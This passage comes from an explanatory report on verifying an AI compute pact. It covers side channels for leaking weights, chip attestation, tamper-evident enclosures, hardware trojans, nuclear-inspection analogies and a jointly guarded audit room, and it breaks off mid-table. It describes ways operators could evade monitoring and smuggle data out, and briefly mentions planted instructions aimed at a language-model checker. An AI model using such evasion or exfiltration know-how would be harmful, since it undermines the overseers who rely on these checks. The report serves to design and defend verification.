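Data could also leave by routes that bypass the gateway, such as radio waves or vibrations in a pipe. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and proposes defences that inspectors could add to existing buildings. The paper came out of a three-week research sprint at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and nobody has tested the complete set of defences.

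| Route | Highest rate cited | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound through metal | 17 megabits per second | Air gaps between racks, vibration isolation below |
| Sound through cooling water | 4 megabits per second, across a pipe and not along it | A tank in which the water falls through air |
| Power cables | Several megabits per second | Filters and added noise |
| Vibrations or extra light in optical fibre | Megabits per second (estimate) | Converters that read and resend the signal |
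| Sound through air | 800 kilobits per second | Metal panels and sensors |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimate) | Grounding the water |
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second | Metal enclosures, jamming and antennas |
| Magnetic fields | 100 bits per second | None, because the rate is so low |

Most of the fastest routes require special transmitters, which inspectors can search for. Ordinary memory chips, however, have produced a radio signal that carried 100 kilobits per second through a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick. MIRI would therefore deal with radio and power cables first.

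A standard formula, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, limits what any of these routes can carry:

bits per second = width of the frequency range × log₂(1 + signal / noise)

Inspectors can weaken a radio signal with metal and filters, or drown it in noise. To limit a signal to about 1 kilobit per second across a one-gigahertz frequency range, they have to keep it at least roughly 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold, but an enclosure for AI racks needs openings for air, power and fibre, which can let signals leak out. Jamming can partly compensate for this. Because the inspectors generate the noise, they can subtract it from what their own antenna picks up and listen for any remaining signals, which the operator can't do.

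MIRI estimates that parts for a group of eight racks cost 35,000 to 150,000 dollars, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, not including guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters would destroy or disable equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. If the operator had modified 1 percent of its racks, inspecting ten would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a modified one.

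The aim is to keep leaks to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each would take more than three years to leak, but this assumes a single leak. A site with 200,000 chips, arranged in groups of eight racks with 72 chips each, would have about 350 groups. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second to the outside, a terabyte could leave in less than eight weeks. The operator would need a working transmitter in every group and a way past the outer walls, which would give inspectors many more chances to find a transmitter. Even so, a pact should limit leaks from the whole site as well as from each group.

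### Results that don't need a fast connection

A limit on outgoing data that would make a large model take decades to send may still let out plenty of text. At 17 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second carries about 300 tokens a second, or 25 million a day. Even at one kilobit a day, an operator could send a password within a day, or a page describing a flaw in widely used software within a couple of weeks. For a developer, the most valuable result of a secret experiment may be the handful of settings that made it work.

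An operator could also keep the hidden model in the data centre and consult it from outside. The operator could send questions in ordinary customer traffic, and only short answers would have to leave undetected. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a similar arrangement for security, in which the most capable models send only a limited number of bits to a weaker model, which writes the full text. If this works well enough for customers, it could also work for a cheating operator. An operator who could get a kilobit out each day could receive a hundred ten-bit answers.

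A person can carry out far more data than any of these channels. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold a terabyte, which would take 51 years to send at 5 kilobits per second. Inspectors would have to search everyone who leaves and check broken disks and servers sent out for repair.

Some results never have to leave. Staff could read a hidden model's answers on a screen inside the building and remember the important ones. The operator could also use the hidden model to improve a declared one, for instance by having it write training data, and then take the declared model out openly. Controls on outgoing data can't prevent either, so the inspector still has to limit the hidden work.

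## Can chips be trusted to report on their owner?

Every check so far either observes the chips from outside or tests records that the operator wrote. A chip could instead log each job itself, sign the log with a key the operator can't reach, and send it to the inspector, who would not have to enter the building or see the model. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that mechanisms built into AI chips could provide highly reliable evidence about how developers build and use AI while preserving privacy.

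Security features inside the chip are also attractive for their precision. They have direct access to the code and data, whereas an inspector with a power meter has to infer the computing from the power draw. Baker and colleagues think that such features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any of their other layers, and that they could support claims 1A, 1B and 2A.

### How a chip vouches for a job

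Some commercial chips already digitally sign statements about the code they run, a process called attestation. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that the message has not changed since.

Suppose an operator wants to prove that one of its chips ran an approved chatbot program:

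1. At the factory, the chip receives its own private key. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its system software and refuses to load anything else. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The chip "measures" the chatbot program, which means that it computes a hash of the code.
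4. The chip signs the hash together with a random number that the inspector has just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hash with her list of approved programs.

The inspector controls only the last step. For each of the others, she depends on the chip's owner, its manufacturer or the manufacturer's government.

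| Step | How the owner could cheat | How the manufacturer or its government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Extract it and sign false reports on another machine | Keep a copy, or certify keys that belong to no real chip |
| Start-up | Interfere with the hardware so that it loads other software | Sign a version of the software with hidden functions |
| Measurement | Make the chip hash one program and run another | Build a chip that does this on command |
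| Report | Hold back reports on forbidden jobs | Hide the owner's secrets in the reports |
| Inspector's check | Get approval for a program that disguises its real purpose | Vouch for a key that it knows someone has stolen |

Withheld reports are a problem even if the chip works perfectly, because a report on one job doesn't cover the next. Baker and colleagues therefore want system software that issues a certificate for every job, on chips where secure boot is permanently on. The operator then couldn't delete a certificate or avoid creating one. The software would also have to recognise a model's weights and training data when the operator has disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

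The manufacturer normally decides which system software a chip will accept. Cancelling the manufacturer's keys under a pact might transfer this authority to the inspector, but the inspector would still need to trust the hardware.

Which side has reason to distrust a chip depends on who made it. If a Chinese data centre uses Huawei chips, an American inspector has to consider that Huawei may be helping the operator. With Nvidia chips, the operator has to consider that Nvidia may be helping the inspector.

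### Guarding a chip from its owner

Vendors built commercial trusted execution environments mainly for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a machine, for example, wants to keep its patient records from hackers, other tenants and curious employees of the cloud company. The cloud company owns the chip, but it guards the building and has a reason to keep the chip secure, because it loses business if the protection fails. Under a verification agreement, the suspected cheater is the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory, buy spares to practise on and spend years looking for a weakness.

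In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on commercial trusted execution environments from several major vendors. Intel and AMD say these products are not meant to withstand such attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud service whose guards can be trusted, but during an inspection the guards may work for the operator who is cheating.

Baker and colleagues describe the track record of hardware security features as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for verifying that a machine is genuine. iPhone security has improved, and publicly known methods of breaking in now work only on phones with software several years out of date. However, several experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues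 recommended reserving a region of the chip exclusively for security, and Nvidia's AI chips lack one.

Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but usually not flaws in the hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

A physical attack is less useful if the operator has to repeat it on every chip. The 4,000 H100s that could reach the example pact's limit in ten weeks would be 2 percent of a 200,000-chip fleet. If tampering leaves marks that the inspector can recognise, examining 150 randomly chosen chips gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. A flaw that the operator can exploit through software is more dangerous, because the attack may work on every chip at once and leave nothing for her to see.

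*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading many small security blocks across a chip. Each block would stop essential operations unless it received up-to-date authorisation, so an attacker would have to get past all of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 such blocks, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. However, if all the blocks share a design flaw, one attack might defeat them all.

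### A second processor in a sealed box

Under flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, a separate processor beside the AI chip would do the reporting. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects it from tampering. The guarantee processor would have an open design, so both sides could search it for hidden functions. It could also reject any change to its rules unless both governments had signed it.

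In the most robust version, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data moving in and out of the AI chip, and the inspector doesn't have to trust what happens inside the chip. One way to build this is to modify the card that connects the chip to the network, which might not require the chipmaker's help. Petrie and Aarne work through an example in which guarantee processors count the FLOP of a training run across many chips, which is the quantity the example pact limits.

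The enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, or tamper-responding, meaning it reacts immediately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-responding enclosure that wipes the secrets on both processors, including the signing key, and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The trigger is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

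Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past work, because a covert adversary will avoid leaving signs that inspectors would find. But a state that is about to leave the pact has no reason to avoid breaking seals, and with a large fleet it could exceed the limit within days. If its chips enforced the pact's rules automatically and destroyed themselves when anyone tried to remove the guarantee processor, the state would first have to find a way to disable these controls on thousands of chips without damaging them.

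Such an enclosure could also destroy chips by accident. If one in 1,000 triggered wrongly each year, an operator with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. Repairs may be a bigger obstacle, since large clusters break down every few hours. Petrie and Aarne want the design either to allow regular maintenance or to let the cluster keep working with some parts broken. They roughly guess that developers would find the burden significant if it raised costs by 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, or 20 percent if leaders strongly supported it.

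Much of this is still at the design stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, and Cankaya and colleagues cite TamperSec, which is working on enclosures for AI hardware. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

### When could most chips have it?

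Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the new functions. The faster options tend to provide weaker protection.

| Where the functions go | Whose help it needs | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside new AI chips or on their circuit boards | The chipmaker's | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier | Outsiders may struggle to audit it |
| Hardware added to existing chips | Less from the chipmaker | Sooner than new chips | An operator may be able to separate it from the chip |
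| New firmware for existing components | The component makers' | Faster than new hardware | Physical attacks can defeat secure boot on some devices |
| Software on the server's main processors | Third parties can write it | Fastest | It depends on existing security features |

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years combines the one to four years it might take to add the functions to all leading designs with the further 2.7 to 3.9 years it would take for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the changeover would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in computing would delay it, because new chips would take longer to outnumber old ones.

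A pact with a low limit would have to wait even longer, because chips too slow for frontier development can still carry out a run of 10^25 FLOP. The inspector would have to keep monitoring old chips by other means until they wore out or were destroyed.

Retrofitting avoids most of this delay. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one form of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. However, a device added later can monitor less than one built into the chip. It could read the AI chip's memory through a standard connector, but the data would pass through several other components first, and a sophisticated operator might falsify the data on the way. Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects cloud customers from snooping, also blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory directly, so this feature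 would have to change before an inspector's device could work.

### Alterations made in the factory

An enclosure can't protect a chip from changes made before the chip was sealed inside. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware trojan. It might leak a signing key or let its maker bypass secure boot. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, notes that the risk of trojans is greatest during design and manufacturing.

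Many companies have a chance to make such a change. Chip designers license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, and one expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about the security of these blocks. The factory supplies another set of basic building blocks, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, and then makes the chip. Another expert in *Chip Backdoors* warns that moving production to one's own country may not be enough, because a foreign government can recruit spies there too.

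*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats to chips from design to manufacture and the available countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who summarise the survey, mention three threats that a software update cannot fix: malicious licensed circuitry, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the chip's package.

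Testing a chip's behaviour rarely reveals a trojan, because the altered circuit can behave normally until it receives a particular signal. If that signal were a single 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second might need almost 600 years to find it.

Testers can also look for unusual power use or timing. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) points out that this approach assumes a trojan complex enough to noticeably change the chip's physical characteristics. A circuit of 40,000 transistors would make up one two-millionth of an H100's transistors, whereas the A100s in the power-meter experiments differed in energy use by as much as 2 to 3 percent. Measuring small areas of the chip separately would help, but the tester would still need a chip known to be clean for comparison.

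The strongest evidence comes from X-raying a chip, or from removing its layers one at a time and photographing them. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that these methods are too slow and costly to use on every chip. It proposes screening all the chips by their power use, testing the suspicious ones further, and doing the full laboratory examination on only a few. But its examples are small controllers in a drone, which are far simpler than AI chips.

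If random sampling were enough, the cost of destroying chips wouldn't be prohibitive. If 1 percent of the chips in a shipment contained trojans, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and taking the sample apart would cost about 9 million dollars in H100s. Recognising the trojan is harder, because the laboratory has to compare billions of transistors with a design that the chipmaker regards as a trade secret, and some changes to the silicon leave the visible layout untouched. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the design files as a task for future research.

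Since no test is reliable by itself, Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several and using the most thorough ones on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral organisations could run the checks, using methods that let companies share data without exposing trade secrets. An AI pact might start by testing guarantee processors or the chips in network taps, since they are simpler than AI chips and a trojan in them could falsify the evidence about many machines.

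### China's complaint about tracking

An exporting country may want chips to report on their owners even without a pact. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. CSIS still warns that such policies could erode the trust on which American dominance of the chip market depends.

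On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors and publicly opposed building kill switches into them.

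The regulator published no technical proof, and Nvidia had no generally accepted way to disprove its claim. Both governments could face the same difficulty under a pact, even if neither had tampered with anything. China would also have commercial reasons to doubt American chips, since it wants its companies to buy domestic ones.

Chips that can lock themselves would make the problem worse, because whoever issues the authorisations could switch off a rival's data centres by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Alternatively, a few of the operator's own chips could issue the authorisations while the inspector watched. The inspector would then learn which chips were running but couldn't stop them.

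### Is a chip that both sides trust worth waiting for?

Supporters of secure chips and guarantee processors expect them to provide detailed evidence automatically, at low cost and with few inspectors on site. Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no third party they would both trust to look inside their AI programmes, so an auditable device would have to do this instead.

Cankaya and colleagues would avoid the problem with a system that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. They cite the survey by Ilhan and colleagues as a reason, since an undetectable trojan matters much less if each side can check what the other's devices do.

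The two camps disagree mainly about whether one state can ever convince another that a chip has not been tampered with. Nuclear arms control offers some evidence. To confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, inspectors need an instrument that both sides trust. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described one built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. They chose such an old design because nobody in 1975 would have thought of sabotaging a future warhead inspection. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and no guarantee processor that simple could keep up with an AI chip.

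Harack and colleagues propose a compromise in which the monitoring hardware does only narrow tasks and the shared data centre does the complex analysis. Baker and colleagues also see advantages in separating the AI hardware from the verification hardware, because each could then specialise. A slow, simple processor is easier to examine than a fast one, and it can be replaced without replacing the AI chip.

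For a pact in the next few years, the evidence favours designs that don't depend on a jointly trusted chip. Today's AI chips were not built to resist tampering by their owners, replacing them would take years, and nobody can yet show a rival that a complex chip is free of trojans. Attestation could still provide extra evidence, particularly about companies whose government isn't helping them cheat. But designs that don't depend on trusted chips rely on guards, network taps and a place to re-examine the operator's work, all of which bring the inspector much closer to the operator's secrets.

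## How can an inspector check the work without learning its secrets?

An inspector who has guards at the doors, taps on the cables and a room for replaying jobs is also well placed to spy. Her government may want the operator's model weights, its customers' data or a list of the military units that use its chips. An operator that fears this will refuse her access, or accept only rules that she can check from a distance. Inspections therefore need to protect the operator's secrets if they are to catch cheating.

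Fear of spying has weakened a treaty before. In early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also gather intelligence. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

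According to the same article, an AI inspector could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even summary reports might reveal the pace of a developer's experiments. Better software for finding cheating in old records could also help an inspector extract secrets from them. The article proposes that monitoring channels separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the operator verify what left the building. It describes the prospect of doing this against a state as conjecture.

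### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty dealt with the problem by keeping inspectors outside. From July 1988, each side could station up to 30 of them permanently at the gate of one factory, an arrangement called portal monitoring. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and the Soviets went to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors at Magna patrolled the fence, watched the traffic and examined only vehicles carrying a missile stage or cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

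Votkinsk was harder because the factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which it allowed. The Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside a closed railcar. Those measurements were enough to tell the missiles apart, but an X-ray can show much more. Soviet officials questioned the storage of data on magnetic tape, the operating procedures and the safety of the rays. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the officials also worried that the machine might reveal design details.

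On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. It waited in the inspectors' compound until 9 March, then left unscanned, as did two more missiles after it. The Americans could only open the first missile's canister and look inside. After the United States officially protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the treaty allowed. Scanning began before the end of the month.

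Both governments had already accepted the rule and the machine in principle, so they disagreed only about how the machine would operate and what else it might record. An AI pact would lead to many more such disputes, because its instruments would handle far more valuable information than the diameter of a rocket.

### Reducing a warhead to pass or fail

Future treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. A warhead's radiation would identify it but also reveal its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, which take the full measurement, analyse it inside a closed box and display only whether the object passed. Kütt and Glaser describe these barriers in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, their paper on the 6502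 instrument.

One method is to test for agreed attributes. A Russian instrument, developed with American support, checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Suppose a warhead contains 3.1 kilograms and has a ratio of 0.06. The instrument measures both numbers, but the inspector sees only three passes. But the owner knows the thresholds and could remove a kilogram of plutonium without failing the test.

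The other method compares the object with a template, a radiation fingerprint from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and colleagues note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020) that an American system called TRIS needs only 16 numbers. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat. But the inspector first needs a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one she picks at random from a deployed missile, and the stored template is also secret.

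Either way, both sides have to trust the same box. The owner has to be sure that it doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't pass a fake warhead. The owner will probably keep the box before the inspection and so have a chance to tamper with it. Once the box has measured a warhead, the owner has good reason not to let it leave, so the inspector may never get to take apart the unit she relied on.

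Examining a duplicate proves little about the original, and tests can miss a hidden function, just as they can in an AI chip. Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories tried building a box from ordinary commercial parts. They bought the parts without revealing the purpose and selected them at random. This makes it hard to sabotage a particular box, but doesn't help if every part of that type has the same flaw.

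Researchers have built several working boxes. Russian and American specialists watched a demonstration of the Russian instrument at Sarov in 2009, and in 2011 a Chinese institute completed one that tests six attributes of plutonium. The difficulty is persuading a rival to trust them. Cankaya says three decades of research have produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple custom chips. He cites a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

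### A measurement that contains no secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, describes an inspection that needs no closed box because it never records the secret. The inspector fires neutrons through the object and counts how many reach each detector on the other side. Before she arrives, the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every total to the same number.

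Suppose that number is 100, there are three detectors, and the fake contains less plutonium in one place, so more neutrons get through there.

| Detector | Starting count | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by the fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 35 | 115 |

For a real warhead, the inspector sees a count of 100 at every detector, so she learns nothing about the design. She can look at all the final data, so no barrier is needed to hide them from her. The fake gives a different count at the third detector. Real counts fluctuate, so she has to look for differences larger than chance would produce.

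The owner could try to make the fake pass by starting its third detector at 65. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. If the altered set is used on the reference warhead, its third detector shows 85. If the owner alters both sets, the reference warhead always fails. Cheating therefore goes undetected at most half the time, and after five rounds with fresh detectors the chance of catching it is 31 in 32, or about 97 percent. Glaser (2015) gives the chance as 95 percent.

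In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues showed experimentally that they could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Their detectors contained no electronics, only droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had simulated an earlier version in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, and could detect the replacement of 800 grams of plutonium with lead. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) describes another method that protects the data without electronics or software. However, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that researchers still haven't fully worked out an optimal protocol.

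No detector can compare two AI jobs in this way. The nearest equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, which is still too slow for most training. Until such proofs are fast enough, some computer has to read the operator's secrets to check the work.

### Glass between the two sides

In Cankaya's system overview, neither side trusts the other's electronics, so each uses its own computers. Both sides need to trust only parts that contain no logic, such as glass fibres and metal enclosures, which is why the design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter". Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the inspector represents a government that is working with all its companies to steal weights, code and training data.

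The most important part is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. Either side can examine the splitter under a microscope or send it to a laboratory. When the inspector's network tap sends her a hash, a splitter sends the same signal to the operator. The operator calculates the hash from its own copy of the traffic and can see at once if the tap has sent anything else.

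Even with a splitter, the tap could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. So the operator's equipment reads the hash and resends it with a new laser, in batches or after random delays, much as the gateway does with traffic leaving the data centre. The operator could change the hash at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's tap, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

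The inspector's requests enter the audit room, the sealed room where the work is checked, over a one-way link. Only the sending end has a laser, only the receiving end has a light sensor, and an optical isolator between them blocks light travelling back toward the sender. Splitters at both ends let the operator watch for any signal coming back.

The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. They come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible. Every cluster receives the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless all their answers are identical, which is a stricter rule than a majority vote. An inspector trying to smuggle out a secret in the answer, or an operator trying to get a false record accepted, would have to corrupt every cluster in the same way, so each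 side is safe as long as its own cluster is sound.

### Why the replaying machine isn't told the answer

Fast computers are hard to secure, even when the inspector owns them. A Chinese inspector might need American AI chips to replay a large model, and someone might have altered them in the factory. Cankaya divides the work between two machines. A fast machine that the inspector doesn't trust does the arithmetic, while a small, simple one that her own country can build and check sends the instructions and compares the results.

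The simple machine sends the fast machine the inputs of the recorded job but not the recorded result. If the fast machine had the result, an altered chip could return it without doing the calculation, and a false record would pass. Without the result, the chip would have to guess, and a random guess at a result as short as 64 bits has less than one chance in 10^19 of being right. The only practical way to match a true record is therefore to do the computation correctly, and if the record is false, the correct result won't match it.

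The method protects the inspector from a wrong answer, but it doesn't stop an altered chip from leaking the weights it is processing, so the fast machines stay inside the sealed room.

### One record from request to verdict

Suppose the inspector already holds the hash of some traffic that includes a chatbot's answer to a customer. She now wants to check it.

1. She picks the hash and sends it into the audit room over the one-way link.
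2. The operator supplies the stored traffic, its description of what the traffic contains, the model's weights and the details needed for an exact replay.
3. Each cluster hashes the traffic, confirms that it matches, and reassembles the question and answer from the packets.
4. Each cluster reruns the model and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each cluster checks whether the pact allows that model and that use.
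6. The clusters compare their verdicts.
7. If they agree, the operator's equipment sends out the verdict in new light, and both sides receive a copy.

If the record passes the check, the message to the inspector can contain only the hash she asked about. If it fails, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The customer's question, the answer and the model's weights stay in the room.

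A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, so 3,000 checks in a year would convey at most 3,000 bits, enough for 375 letters of plain text. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take more than two billion years.

Even a few bits can be valuable if the inspector chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one customer from a million. The operator therefore has to approve the programs that run in the room, and Cankaya suggests that the simple machines could check for both sides' signatures before running one. The inspector loses an advantage, because an operator that approves every test also knows what she is looking for, but she can still choose records the operator doesn't expect.

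Some questions also require judgement, such as whether a conversation helped somebody plan a fraud. Cankaya mentions a design in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits each answer to two bits. The files might contain instructions meant to mislead the model, and nobody has shown how well such a model would withstand attacks by a state.

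Outside the room, the inspector also learns roughly how busy the data centre is from the number of hashes she receives. If the operator labels the hashes, for instance as answers or file downloads, she can choose her checks better but also learns more about how the operator uses its machines. The operator could hide changes in traffic by sending a fixed number of hashes per minute, some of them hashes of filler data.

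### How much can deliberate faults leak?

Because all the clusters must agree, any one of them can block a verdict by giving a wrong answer. The inspector's cluster has access to the operator's secrets and could leak them through deliberate faults, with a verdict standing for 0 and a missing verdict for 1. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

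He doesn't propose a number. Even a small budget can leak more than it seems to, because the cluster can choose which checks to spoil as well as how many. If the budget allows three faults in 3,000 checks, there are about 4.5 billion ways to choose up to three, so the pattern can convey about 32 bits. The table gives the maximum for other budgets.

| Faults allowed in 3,000 checks | Most they can convey |
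|---|---|
| No limit | 3,000 bits |
| 30 | 239 bits |
| 3 | 32 bits |
| 3, with a single verdict for every 100 checks | 12 bits |

With 30 faults, the cluster could send nearly all of a 256-bit encryption key. Grouping the checks reduces the leak because the inspector can't see which check in a group of a hundred failed, but it also makes a real violation harder to trace. The leak also grows with the number of checks. Cankaya expects millions a day, and at one million, allowing 0.1 percent of them to fail would let out about 11,000 bits daily. Since a few thousand checks a year are enough to enforce the example pact on 200,000 chips, the operator has good reason to refuse the rest.

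A budget of zero would be unworkable, because honest computers fail occasionally. The operator could also abuse the budget by having its own cluster block a verdict that would expose it. The two sides would therefore have to repeat any check that ended in a fault. The third cluster helps because it can indicate which of the other two gave the odd answer.

The audit room also needs much stricter protection against leaks by radio or sound than the rest of the building, where leaks of a few kilobits per second may be tolerable. The inspector's own equipment handles the weights there, and Cankaya warns that even a handful of leaked bits could matter. But the room may need only three server racks, which makes it practical for both sides to guard it closely.

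He would prefer a room in every monitored data centre, so that confidential data never have to leave it, even in encrypted form. But every extra room is another place where secrets could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send its data to them.

### How much of this exists?

The overview is a working draft that Cankaya published partly so that specialists would correct it. He leaves some basic practical questions open, including how to install each side's equipment securely, how to supply the room with power and which device should feed in the data. Any of these could give one side a way to tamper. Readers have objected that the design does nothing about data centres the inspector doesn't know about. He replied that this is an important problem that needs a mostly political solution.

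He designed the system mainly around inference, which fits into closed units of a few hundred chips. Training may need a closed unit as large as the whole cluster, or taps on the much busier internal links.

Replaying training is also slow in such a small room. One step of Llama 3.1 took 16,384 H100s about 6.2 seconds, so a rack with 72 chips of the same speed would need about 24 minutes. That is acceptable for one step, but the replay has to start from saved weights. If the operator saves them every 500 steps, checking a step just before the next save takes about eight days. Honest replays also tend to differ slightly, so the clusters could reach different results in a borderline case, and each mismatch would look like a fault. Training methods in which groups of chips rarely communicate might help, since inspectors could replay one group's work by itself.

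Engineers have already built some of the parts. Optical splitters and one-way links are sold commercially, and aircraft have long used redundant computers that must agree, though they guard against breakdowns rather than sabotage. Cankaya also cites TrustGuard, a prototype in which a small, simple device checks a processor's work before releasing any output. Its design takes only 3,543 lines of code, short enough for engineers to attempt to prove mathematically that it is correct. But TrustGuard relies on a single trusted device, while the audit room has to satisfy two sides that don't trust each other's devices.

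*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first version to build, which would combine devices added to existing data centres with a checking cluster that can send out very little information. The participants were still planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts and discussing how to avoid giving attackers new ways in. By the end of 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete audit room or let a hostile team attack one. Cankaya also found essentially no researchers in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, so one of the two states that would have to trust the design has had little part in developing it.

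## What do several imperfect checks achieve together, and what follows an alarm?

Inspectors will have to rely on several weaker checks at once until somebody builds an audit room and lets a hostile team attack it. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checks can fail together. Each new check also adds its own false alarms.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the available checks into six layers, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer is a group of similar methods that together cover all four claims, so any one layer could in principle verify a pact alone.

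| Layer | What it observes | What it trusts | How ready it is | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
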